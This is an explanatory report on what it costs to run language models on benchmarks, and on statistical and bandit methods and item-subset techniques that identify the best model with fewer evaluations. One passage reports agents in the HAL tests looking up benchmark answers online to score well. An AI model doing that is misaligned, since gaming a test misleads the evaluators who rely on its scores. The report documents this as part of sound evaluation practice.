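# Evaluating many language models cheaply: the cost of full benchmark runs and methods that find the best models with fewer evaluations

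## What does it mean to find the best of many language models?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in response to a prompt. Researchers and companies compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way to score the answers. The usual comparison runs every model on every question and ranks the models by average score on a leaderboard. The number of runs is therefore the number of models times the number of questions. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, 2024) studies the search for a good prompt among 205 wordings, where testing every wording on 784 school mathematics problems takes 160,720 runs.

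Someone who wants only the best model does not need most of the results from full benchmark runs, and researchers have proposed many methods that use fewer evaluations. But they define the task in different ways, so a method that reduces evaluations under one definition may be of little use under another.

### The score matrix

Zhou and colleagues write the comparison as a score matrix with a row for each of m candidates and a column for each of n items, where an item is one question or task. The cell Sᵢⱼ holds candidate i's score on item j, a number between 0 and 1. For a question with a single right answer, the score is either 1 or 0. A leaderboard reports the average of each row, μᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ. One evaluation fills one cell, and a full evaluation fills all m × n.

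The candidates can also be one model with different prompts, one model with different sampling settings (such as temperature, which controls how random its output is), or training checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different stages of training.

In slides for their paper, Zhou and colleagues use a toy matrix:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
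| Candidate A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Candidate B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Candidate C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

After three items each, A and B have three points and C has none. C can now score at most 0.4, which A and B have already passed, so the tester can skip C's last two items and find the same winner with thirteen evaluations instead of fifteen. In a larger matrix, the tester usually has to drop a model like C on strong evidence, long before there is proof.

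### Three separate costs

Filling a cell can cost money in three ways. Generating the candidate's answer takes paid calls to a model or time on a graphics processor. Scoring the answer costs almost nothing when a program compares two strings, but much more when a judge model (a second language model that grades outputs) or a person has to read the text. Scoring also needs a label, the reference answer or human verdict that determines what counts as good, and on a new task an expert may have to write it.

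The costs of generating outputs and of collecting human verdicts on individual outputs both grow with m × n. The cost of reference answers grows only with n, because every row uses the same answer key.

A method that chooses which candidate to run next therefore saves generation and scoring costs, but a benchmark with a published answer key has no labeling costs to reduce. Select-LLM, which Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) present in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, reduces labeling costs instead. It compares the candidates' outputs to decide which items people should label, so it needs every candidate's output on every item before labeling begins. Durmazkeser and colleagues report label savings of up to 81.8% over the strongest rival method. Zhou and colleagues report savings of 85–95% on model costs against a full evaluation. The two figures can't be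 meaningfully ranked because they measure different costs against different baselines.

### What counts as success

The simplest goal is to find the best model, the one whose row in the score matrix has the highest average. Researchers measure success by the identification probability, which is how often a method returns that model within its budget. They usually estimate it with a replay experiment, which takes a complete score matrix and reveals a cell only when the method selects it. Durmazkeser and colleagues, for example, drew 1,000 random subsets from each of 23 datasets and counted how often their method returned the model that led on the whole subset.

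Identification probability counts all mistakes equally, while simple regret accounts for their size. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) defines simple regret as the best average minus the expected average of the chosen candidate. Suppose three candidates have true averages of 80.0%, 79.9% and 60%. A method that picks at random between the top two has an identification probability of only 50%, but its simple regret is 0.05 points. A method that picks the best candidate 95% of the time and the 60% one otherwise has a much higher identification probability, but its simple regret is 1 point.

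In real data too, a method can often find the best model and still pick a much worse one in some trials. Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With enough labels to find the best model in 70% of trials, its pick fell at least 14.4% short of the best score in the worst 5% of trials. Labelling the same number of items at random reduced that shortfall to 2.4%. With enough labels for Select-LLM to find the best model in 80% of trials, its shortfall dropped to 2.2%.

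Simple regret comes from the theory of bandit algorithms, which use the results so far to decide what to test next. The word "bandit" refers to slot machines. Each candidate model is an arm, and running it on a random item is a pull. Most bandit theory deals with cumulative regret, the total lost over all the pulls. That total matters to a website that earns money from advertisements while testing them, but a benchmark tester loses nothing extra when a weak model answers badly during the test. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the tighter the limit on cumulative regret, the larger the simple regret that remains possible at the end. A standard bandit algorithm is therefore unsuitable for choosing a model unless it is modified.

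Many testers would settle for a near-best candidate. *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond* (Jourdan, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2023) accepts any candidate whose average is within a fixed distance ε of the best. Durmazkeser and colleagues use a proportion, accepting any score of at least (1 − δ) times the best. If the best model scores 80%, a tolerance of one percentage point accepts scores from 79%, and a tolerance of one percent accepts scores from 79.2%. If the best model scores 30%, the cutoffs are 29% and 29.7%. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) counts labels at four tolerances from 2.5% down to 0.1%, and saving labels at a loose tolerance is not equivalent to saving them at a tight one.

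Other testers want to find the top few models, perhaps to put three of them through a more expensive trial. Others, such as leaderboard publishers, want the full ranking, which requires the most evaluation because every pair of neighbouring models must be told apart. Zhou and colleagues consider it wasteful for a developer who will deploy one configuration to establish which one ranks 84th out of 100.

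### Fixed budget and fixed confidence

Whatever the goal, the problem can be set up with either a fixed budget or a fixed confidence. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives step-by-step protocols for both. Under a fixed budget, the tester first sets the number of evaluations, B. At each step the algorithm picks a candidate, runs it and records the score. After B evaluations it returns its choice. A good algorithm rarely returns the wrong candidate.

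Under fixed confidence, the tester chooses a tolerable failure rate, say 5%, and sets no limit on evaluations. The steps are the same, except that after each one a stopping rule checks whether there is enough evidence. Once there is, the algorithm stops and returns a candidate, with a guarantee that the choice is wrong at most 5% of the time. A good algorithm stops early. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) describes fixed confidence as a problem of when to stop and fixed budget as a problem of how to allocate resources.

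Fixed confidence requires a guarantee that a fixed budget does not, and Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the fixed-budget problem is never much harder. They convert any good fixed-confidence algorithm into a fixed-budget one by splitting the budget into equal stages. The first stage runs the algorithm with an extremely strict failure rate, which it will probably not meet in time, and each later stage relaxes the rate. The procedure returns the candidate from the first stage in which the algorithm stops before using up its share of the budget. The conversion adds a logarithmic factor to the number of evaluations, which is small in theory but can still matter to someone paying per call.

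Many methods for language models, including those of Zhou and colleagues and Durmazkeser and colleagues, work with a fixed budget. The user gets the name of a model but no indication of how much to trust that choice.

### How many items it takes

All of this is difficult only because a score on a limited number of items is noisy. For right-or-wrong items, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error, the typical size of that noise, as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of items. A model with a true score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points on 1,000 items, so its measured score will fall between roughly 77.5% and 82.5% about 95% of the time.

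Suppose two models have true scores of 80% and 81%, and each answers its own 1,000 items. The variances of their measured scores add, so the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The weaker model will then come out ahead nearly three times in ten.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a gap. For models that answer separate items it reduces to

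n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / gap².

The two constants correspond to the usual standards, a 5% chance of seeing a difference between equal models and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Distinguishing a model with 80% accuracy from one with 81% takes about 25,000 items per model, more than most benchmarks contain. Running both models on the same items lowers this number, because models tend to fail on the same hard questions. Distinguishing 80% from 60% takes about 80 items per model. Picking the better of those two models takes even fewer, since after 40 items each, the weaker one leads only about one time in fifty.

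The required number of items is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the items needed. Testing every candidate on the same number of items is therefore wasteful. Suppose there are 100 candidates, one with a true score of 80%, four at 78% and ninety-five at 60%. By the formula, telling the best candidate from the four at 78% takes about 6,500 items per candidate, while ruling out one at 60% takes about 80. Giving all 100 candidates 6,500 items takes 650,000 evaluations. Giving 6,500 to each of the top five and 80 to each of the others takes about 40,000, but this requires knowing the gaps beforehand. A real method must estimate them from early, noisy scores. With 99 rivals, it also needs a stricter significance threshold than 5%, because at 5% at least one rival is quite likely to pass the test by chance.

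Bandit theory measures the difficulty of a comparison with one number, H, the sum of 1/gap² over all the candidates except the best. Zhou and colleagues computed H for real score matrices. For 154 models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, H was 966. Removing GPT-4 Turbo raised it to 4,462, because the remaining top models were much closer together. For the 205 prompts compared on school mathematics, H was 107,445, about two thirds of the number of cells in the whole matrix, which leaves far fewer evaluations to save.

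Accepting a near-best model saves the most evaluations when rivals are close to the leader. Jourdan and colleagues show that finding a model within ε of the best takes on the order of the sum, over all rivals, of the smaller of 1/ε² and 1/gap², where the gap is how far the rival trails the leader. A rival 0.1 points behind adds 1,000,000 to this sum if the tester insists on the single best model, but only 10,000 if the tester accepts any model within one point of it.

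### The benchmark as population or as sample

"True score", as used so far, could mean either a model's average over the items of this benchmark or its average over all the similar tasks it might meet later. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

On the first reading, the benchmark is the whole population. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) defines a model's true score this way, as its average over every item in the benchmark, so error comes only from items the model has not been tested on. If a model is at 80% after answering 500 of 1,000 items, that result estimates its full-benchmark score with a standard error of about 1.3 points. The standard error is 1.8 points if the result is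 used to estimate the model's score on the wider population of such tasks, and it would still be 1.3 points after all 1,000 items.

Most models choose their words partly at random, so a second run can change a cell. Miller considers a case in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. In that case, having the model answer each item many times would remove up to two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error). The remaining third comes from the choice of items.

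Whether "best" means best on a benchmark's fixed items or across a wider population of items depends on the purpose. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, treats the fixed items as the target for reporting results on a published benchmark or auditing an item bank, and the wider population as the target when the items stand in for other tasks. The wider population is therefore the target for anyone choosing a model to use. The choice of target can change the conclusion. NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

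When the top scores on a leaderboard are close, which model ranks first can depend on which tasks the benchmark includes. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, re-ranked 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, using thousands of random resamples of the tasks. Two entries shared the lead at 79.2%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. By their test, the tasks cannot reliably separate a leading group of 13 entries. They also estimate that the top score is about 0.9 points too high, because the entry that leads a noisy ranking has probably been lucky. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on selected subsets of five benchmarks. The overall order barely changed, but the order of near-tied models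 could depend on which items were included.

A replay experiment treats the leader of the full matrix as the true best, so on SWE-bench Verified it would count choosing the third-placed entry as an error. That is too harsh for someone who wants a model for future work. A more sensible goal is to find a model within about a point of the best, which also takes far fewer evaluations.

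## What does it cost to run every model on every item?

The cost of a full evaluation is a product of four numbers:

cost = candidates × items × repeats × price per evaluation

The price per evaluation includes scoring. Repeats are extra runs of the same item, which average out the randomness in a model's answers.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models and publishes rankings, combined nine benchmarks in its main index in November 2026. Running all nine takes 6,252 attempts per model, including one at each of 3,000 knowledge questions and three at each of 66 command-line tasks. Ranking twenty models therefore takes about 125,000 attempts, and comparing different prompts or settings would take more.

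### What published benchmark runs have cost

Most of the figures in the table below come from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The AlpacaEval figure comes from Zhou and colleagues. The last three rows involve agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser.

| Benchmark | What the cost covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | 30 models on 42 types of task | about $100,000 |
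| AlpacaEval (May 2024) | 153 models on one set of instructions | almost $800 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, HAL (2025) | 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks | about $40,000 |
| GAIA (2026) | one agent on 165 research questions | up to $2,829 |
| PaperBench (2025) | one agent reproducing 20 machine learning papers | about $9,500 |

HELM, a broad test suite from Stanford, cost an average of about $3,300 per model to run, while AlpacaEval cost about $5. Among the models that the Stanford researchers paid to use, the cost of running HELM ranged from $85 to $10,926.

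*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports costs in the most detail. Its program runs agents on benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, and records the cost of every call to a model. It spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts the time from weeks to hours. The 21,730 evaluations cost an average of about $1.84 each.

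Running nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, an average of about $494 for each of the 81 model-benchmark pairs. At that rate, adding a tenth model would cost about $4,400. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would raise the total to about $320,000.

Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run of most configurations, so they could not estimate how much the scores vary between runs. That variation can be large. Hugging Face cites a drop on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, from 60% success on a single run to 25% when an agent must succeed on all eight attempts at a task.

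Repeats are nonetheless an expensive way to make a ranking more reliable. In Miller's example, eight repeats cut the variance of a score by about 58% if the score is meant to estimate performance on similar tasks in general. Running eight times as many items once each would cost the same and cut the variance by 87.5%. But agent benchmarks often don't have more items, and HAL's version of SWE-bench Verified has only 50.

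### Why the average is a poor guide

The $494 average is a poor basis for a budget. Kapoor and colleagues tested many models with more than one setting or supporting program, so the $40,000 covered 186 benchmark runs at about $215 each. A run is one configuration going through one whole benchmark. The average run cost $13 on ScienceAgentBench, which has data analysis tasks, but over $450 on Online Mind2Web, which has tasks on live websites.

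Individual runs differ much more in cost. Of the runs on HAL's public leaderboard that Hugging Face lists, the cheapest cost $0.12 and the most expensive $2,829, more than 20,000 times as much. The cost of adding a model depends mostly on which model it is. When Kapoor and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four of the benchmarks with the same supporting programs, the four runs cost about $2,730 for Opus and $39 for Flash. They estimated that testing Opus on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else together, and decided not to do it.

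On eight of HAL's nine benchmarks, some cheaper run was at least as accurate as the most expensive one. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, Claude Opus 4.1 with tools cost $625 and solved 7.7% of the problems, while OpenAI's o4-mini, with a plain prompt and no tools, cost $1.74 and solved 9.2%. The two may be equally good, since they differ by only one problem out of 65, but the Claude run cost 359 times as much.

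A tester can get a more realistic estimate by running each model on a few items and multiplying its average cost per item by the total number of items. This estimate can still be wrong on agent benchmarks, where a few very long attempts may account for much of the cost.

### What makes a run expensive

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and charge more for output than for input. Prices differ greatly between models. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, a million input tokens cost $15 for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

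The number of tokens varies too, because reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, testing 12 reasoning models in early 2025 cost about $5,200 in total, while testing more than 80 other models cost about $2,400. That is an average of roughly $430 per reasoning model and at most about $30 for each of the others.

The number of tokens a model writes can affect its cost more than the price per token does. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on its index. Both charge $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. But Astra wrote about 27,000 output tokens per task and cost $3.26 on average, while Fable wrote about 78,000 and cost $7.63. Astra's cost per task ranged from $0.82 at its lowest reasoning setting to $3.26 at its highest.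 But a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of the 36 comparisons that Kapoor and colleagues made.

Agents also use a great deal of input, because the program usually sends the model the history of the task again at every step. The software around the model, called a scaffold, supplies its prompts and tools and decides what happens next. Kapoor and colleagues ran several models on Online Mind2Web with two scaffolds, Browser-Use and SeeAct:

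| Model | Browser-Use | SeeAct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,577 (40.0% correct) | $246 (36.7%) |
| GPT-5 | $736 (32.0%) | $171 (42.3%) |

Browser-Use cost more with both models, but it gave better results with Claude and worse results with GPT-5. To find the best combination, an evaluator therefore has to treat each pairing of model and scaffold as a separate candidate, which multiplies the cost again.

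Some benchmarks also need expensive hardware. In MLE-bench, an agent has 24 hours on a graphics processor for each of 75 machine learning competitions. Hugging Face estimates that a run costs $2,700 for hardware and about $5,500 in total, including model calls.

### The cost of scoring

Scoring with a judge model can cost more than the run itself, depending on the judge. On PaperBench, running an agent based on OpenAI's o1 model costs about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading with o3-mini, a small judge model, adds $66 per paper, or $1,320 in total. Grading with o1 would cost about $830 per paper, roughly twice as much as the run.

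Human graders are usually slower and more expensive than automated ones. PaperBench's grading scheme has 8,316 criteria. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 139 hours to grade one agent, which would cost about $6,900 at $50 an hour. Ten agents would take about 1,390 hours.

Automatic scoring can still leave work for people. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, Princeton University's *HAL* website lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.8% under automatic scoring. Manual scoring raised this to 95.5%. An error that large could easily change which model ranks first.

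### Paying for the same test again

Developers pay for evaluation many times while they build a model. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models in its Pythia family, or 2,464 in total, so researchers could study how models change during training. Hugging Face cites a warning by Perlitz and colleagues that evaluating checkpoints may cost more than training the model. This is most likely for small models, which are cheap to train.

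Different groups also pay for overlapping tests. A developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may all run the same models on the same benchmark. Hugging Face reports that Franck Ndzomga, a researcher who contributed to HAL, spent $46,000 on 242 agent runs to reproduce HAL's tests separately.

Mistakes also add to the cost. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard results they had already paid for when they found that one τ-bench scaffold contained examples from the benchmark, which gave its agents an unfair advantage.

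### Is benchmarking getting cheaper?

Testing a model of a given quality is getting cheaper, but testing the newest models is getting more expensive. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured both trends in *The Price of Progress* by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025.

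The cost of reaching a fixed score fell about 5-fold per year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and about 12-fold per year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was also close to 5-fold, but it was based on so few models that the data are consistent with no fall.

Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold per year. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how both can be true. If the price of running a model falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the cost of getting the best score rises tenfold. Across all the models in their data, the cost of a benchmark run stayed the same or rose.

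The figures from late 2026 fit this pattern. In September, Artificial Analysis found that the open model GLM-5.3-Flash matched the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at $0.25 per task, compared with $1.40 for Terra. Costs rose at the top of the ranking. The leading model in July, Claude Fable 5, cost $2.75 per task. Its successor, Fable 5.1, cost $7.63 in September and $10.85 on a later version of the index.

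Part of that increase comes from changes to the tests. GPT-6 Astra's cost per task rose from $3.26 to $6.24 with no change in its token prices, because Artificial Analysis had replaced several of the benchmarks and changed how they were weighted.

The total bill is harder to work out. Multiplying the current cost per task, $6.24, by 6,252 attempts gives $39,000, which is far too high because $6.24 is a weighted average in which long agent tasks count for much more than short questions. Token counts give a better estimate. Astra used 1.68 billion input tokens and 54.3 million output tokens on the whole index at its highest setting. Those tokens cost about $4,400 if every input token qualified for the 90% discount on text the provider has recently processed, and about $19,500 if none did. Judge models and computing environments cost extra.

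### Who can afford to check

Hugging Face argues that these costs are shutting out people who could independently check developers' claims, such as university researchers, journalists and government safety institutes. Comparing six agents on PaperBench with three runs each would cost more than $150,000. If only developers can pay for reliable results, they will be the main source of evidence about their own models.

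Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, gives another reason to pay for testing early. Testing the newest capabilities thoroughly may cost millions of dollars a year, but they soon become cheap enough for many people to use. If society waits until testing is affordable, it will learn what the models can do at about the same time as everyone gets access to them.

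HAL's experience supports part of this argument. Kapoor and colleagues report that Anthropic by default limited even its highest-tier customers to $5,000 of spending per month, so larger tests needed the company's approval. HAL relies on grants and free credits from OpenAI and Google, whose models it ranks. Gundlach and colleagues note that the expense has shifted independent testing towards private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which publish only some of their data.

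Small groups can still test many models on question-and-answer benchmarks, and cheap models cost little to run even on agent tasks. Running Gemini 2.0 Flash on all of HAL's GAIA questions cost $7.80. Governments can also afford more than universities. Hugging Face mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute has run agent tests with millions of steps. The costs mainly keep small groups from testing the most expensive agents, whose abilities are also the newest and least understood, and from repeating tests often enough to trust the results.

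### Sharing results

Hugging Face proposes publishing the score on every item, along with the model's settings and the full record of each attempt, so that other groups could reuse the results instead of paying for them again. Most reports give only an average, which is of little use for comparing a new model with earlier ones on the same items.

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, runs a project called Every Eval Ever to make this easier. It provides a common file format, programs that check files against it, and converters for the output of popular testing tools. Dozens of contributors have added results to its public collection.

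Hugging Face claims that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all the methods for shortening benchmarks combined. It gives no calculation, and its other figures suggest the opposite. Using every result twice would halve the cost, but the article reports that one way of shortening agent benchmarks cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5, and that shortening simpler benchmarks cuts them by a factor of 100 or more. Sharing results loses no information, however, because the second group gets the full set of scores. The two approaches can also be combined, since many shortening methods need complete results from earlier models.

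Reusing earlier results is safe only when the test conditions match. Kapoor and colleagues found that one provider had replaced a DeepSeek model with a newer version under the same name, so results before and after the change were not comparable. Differences in scaffolds are a bigger obstacle, since earlier researchers had tested at least four of the same models with the same scaffold on only two of HAL's nine benchmarks.

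Publishing full records can also spoil a benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues caught agents looking up the answers online, sometimes by finding the benchmark's data on Hugging Face. Princeton therefore encrypts HAL's records to keep scrapers from collecting them, and gives researchers a program to decrypt them.

Sharing results helps least when someone wants to know whether a newly released model is the best. Results for older models may be available, but somebody still has to pay to run the new model on every item.

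## Can a smaller fixed set of items replace the full benchmark?

The simplest way to test a new model more cheaply is to ask it fewer questions. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, has about 14,000 items, so a 100-item version costs about 1/140 as much to run. Every model answers the same short test, and the tester ranks the results as usual.

Since 2023, researchers have reported savings of 100-fold or more from using a smaller fixed set of items. Later work confirms that a short test can separate strong models from weak ones. It gives less support to the ideas that the items need careful choosing and that a short test can identify the best of several closely matched models.

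### Random subsets

*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) tested how well random subsets of HELM, the Stanford test suite, preserve its ranking of models. The study used the published scores of 37 models on HELM's 16 core scenarios, which are tasks such as question answering and summarization, with about 65,000 items in all. It drew samples repeatedly to see how often the ranking changed. With a tenth of the items per scenario, the ranking stayed almost the same. With one item in 400, the models still fell into the same small groups. Dropping whole scenarios changed the ranking much more, because it depended heavily on which tasks were included. It is therefore better to shrink HELM by using fewer items per scenario than by removing scenarios.

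Adjacent models in the HELM ranking often swapped places even when Perlitz and colleagues used every item. A quarter of the computation was enough to keep the average chance of a swap below 5% for models two places apart, and a hundredth was enough for models further apart. They concluded that even the full benchmark could not reliably identify the best model. HELM's scoring method contributed to this because it ranks each model by the share of its rivals that it beats. The top two models switched places depending on whether a weaker third model, Cohere Medium, was in the comparison.

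Their procedure, Flash-HELM, tests weak models on few items. A new model first answers 20 items per scenario and gets a provisional rank. Suppose it ranks 30th, with a margin of error of six places. Its best possible rank is 24th, still in the bottom tier (20th and below), so testing stops. Otherwise the model goes on to 50 items, then 200, then 1,000, then the full set. Perlitz and colleagues tested Flash-HELM on seven models they had not used to design it. The ranks were close to HELM's, with up to 200 times less computation. Flash-HELM saves the most computation on weak models, and any model that might be the best still has to answer nearly the full benchmark.

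### Choosing items from past results

A random sample of questions can be unrepresentative, for example by including too many easy ones. If earlier models have already answered the whole benchmark, their results can help a tester choose a better sample.

*Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) found that models' confidence in the right answer rises and falls together on many pairs of items. A model that does well on one item of such a pair tends to do well on the other, so one can stand for both. The method groups these related items and picks one representative, an anchor point, from each group. It then estimates a new model's score by averaging its results on the anchors, weighted by group size. If three anchors represent 60%, 30% and 10% of the items and a model gets the first and third right, its estimated score is 70%. On six language classification benchmarks, 1 to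 30 anchor points ranked 87 combinations of model and prompt more accurately than the same number of random items.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, borrowed a technique from school and university entrance exams called item response theory, or IRT. It gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

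P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. Suppose two models have abilities of 0.5 and 1.5, and an item has difficulty 1. If the item's discrimination is 3, the weaker model has an 18% chance of getting it right and the stronger one 82%, so the item separates them well. If its discrimination is 0.5, the chances are 44% and 56%, so the item separates them poorly.

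The tinyBenchmarks version gives each model several abilities, since a model can be good at one subject and poor at another. It works as follows:

1. Collect the results of many earlier models on every item, and find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that fit them best.
2. Group the items with similar values into 100 clusters, and keep the item nearest the center of each.
3. Run the new model on those 100 items, and estimate its abilities from its answers.
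4. Use the formula to predict its chance of success on each of the other 13,900 or so items, and average these chances with the actual results.
5. Blend this estimate with the weighted average of the 100 actual scores. The actual scores get more weight as their number grows.

Maia Polo and colleagues used published results for 395 models and set aside a quarter of them for testing. The estimated MMLU scores were off by about 2 percentage points on average, and by no more than 4 for almost every model.

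Random sampling alone would achieve most of the 140-fold saving. For a model that gets 70% right, the average error is about 3.7 points with 100 random questions and 2 points with about 330. Going from 14,000 to 330 cuts the number of questions by a factor of about 42. The clustering and the formula together cut it by a further factor of about three.

### Selected items against random ones

In April 2026, Hugging Face listed Flash-HELM, tinyBenchmarks and Anchor Points as methods that work on simple question-and-answer benchmarks. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are less favorable to tinyBenchmarks and Anchor Points, the two that select items.

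*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. Each method could use the old models' full results but only 50 answers from each new model. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

| Method | New models similar to the old ones | New models stronger than the old ones |
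|---|---|---|
| Average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random items plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |

The last method picks items at random and uses the old models to learn how scores on those items relate to scores on the full benchmark. It beat tinyBenchmarks among similar models, which suggests that the choice of items matters less than how the tester uses the answers.

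For the right-hand column, Zhang and colleagues used the weakest half of the models as the old ones and the strongest 30% as the new ones. This resembles testing a newly released leading model to see whether it beats all earlier ones. The regression was badly wrong because it had learned only from weak models, and tinyBenchmarks was no better than a random sample. Only one method still helped, with an error of 4.0 points. It averages a random sample and uses predictions just to adjust that average.

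Zhang and colleagues also state that random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many items. Their averages support this for stronger models, where 100 random items gave an error of 3.1 points, but not for similar models, where regression on 50 items had a lower error (2.9 points) than the average of 100 random items (3.3 points).

Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, tested tinyBenchmarks on the data that it came from. They fitted it to 300 of the 395 models and estimated the scores of the 95 newest on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks with 28,659 items. These are the average errors in points:

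| Items per model | Random items | tinyBenchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 143 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 287 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 573 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The random sample improves steadily as it grows, while tinyBenchmarks levels off. The likely cause is that the IRT formula fits the models poorly. Maia Polo and colleagues had warned that its predictions would then stay wrong however many items the new model answers. They recommend regularly updating the items and fitted values with results from newer models.

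Other 2026 results also favor random items once more than about a hundred are kept. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues, 2026) used the scores of 66 models on four benchmarks. Anchor points ranked models less accurately than random items when about a quarter of the items were kept, and were slightly ahead only when about 11 remained, which is within the range that Vivek and colleagues had studied. In *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), choosing items by IRT did not reliably beat choosing them at random at any subset size. However, that comparison favored random items because the reference ranking came from the same fitted IRT model.

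### Benchmarks with no past results

Selecting items from past results also requires results from many models. The published tinyBenchmarks subsets are based on results from about 300 models. These were free to download for MMLU, but nobody has such data for a new or private benchmark. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) had results from only 18 models for its set of 35 recent benchmarks, and found that the item values IRT learned from so few models were unstable.

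They instead chose items based on the text. A language model converts each question and its reference answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, and questions with similar content get similar numbers. An algorithm then adds items one at a time so that every question in the full collection has a close match in the subset. With subsets of 70 to 200 items, this method estimated the models' scores more accurately than 12 other methods. Methods that selected the most difficult or most informative items tended to take too many from a single benchmark.

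Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each item from 0 to 5 on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science, and used these ratings to choose a varied subset. They tested the method with six recent models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of academic questions with no public item-level results. With 1% of the items, the average error was 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for randomly chosen items. With 2%, the errors were close, at 2.9 and 3.2 points.

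Kjorvezir and colleagues used embeddings to remove questions that resembled each other. On all four benchmarks, their recommended subsets reproduced the full ranking about as well as random subsets of the same size, and usually slightly worse. They found that this was because similar wording adds almost nothing to subject and difficulty in predicting whether a model will pass both questions. On GPQA's science questions, a model got the same result on a dropped question and its nearest remaining neighbor 58.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% for pairs matched only in subject and difficulty.

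These results conflict less than they seem to. Yao's subsets had only two to six items per benchmark, so a few unlucky draws could seriously distort the results, while Kjorvezir's recommended subsets had 116 to 332 items from a single benchmark. Careful selection is worth the effort mainly for very short tests.

### The top of the ranking

An average error of 2 points matters a lot when models have close scores. If two models are half a point apart on MMLU, the better one answers about 70 more of its 14,000 questions correctly. On a 100-item test, the expected difference is half a question.

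If the errors in two models' estimated scores are independent and average 2 points each, the weaker model scores higher 44% of the time when the true gap is half a point, 29% at 2 points, 8% at 5 points and 0.2% at 10 points. Even if testing both models on the same items removed 90% of the variance in the difference, the weaker model would still score higher about a third of the time at a gap of half a point.

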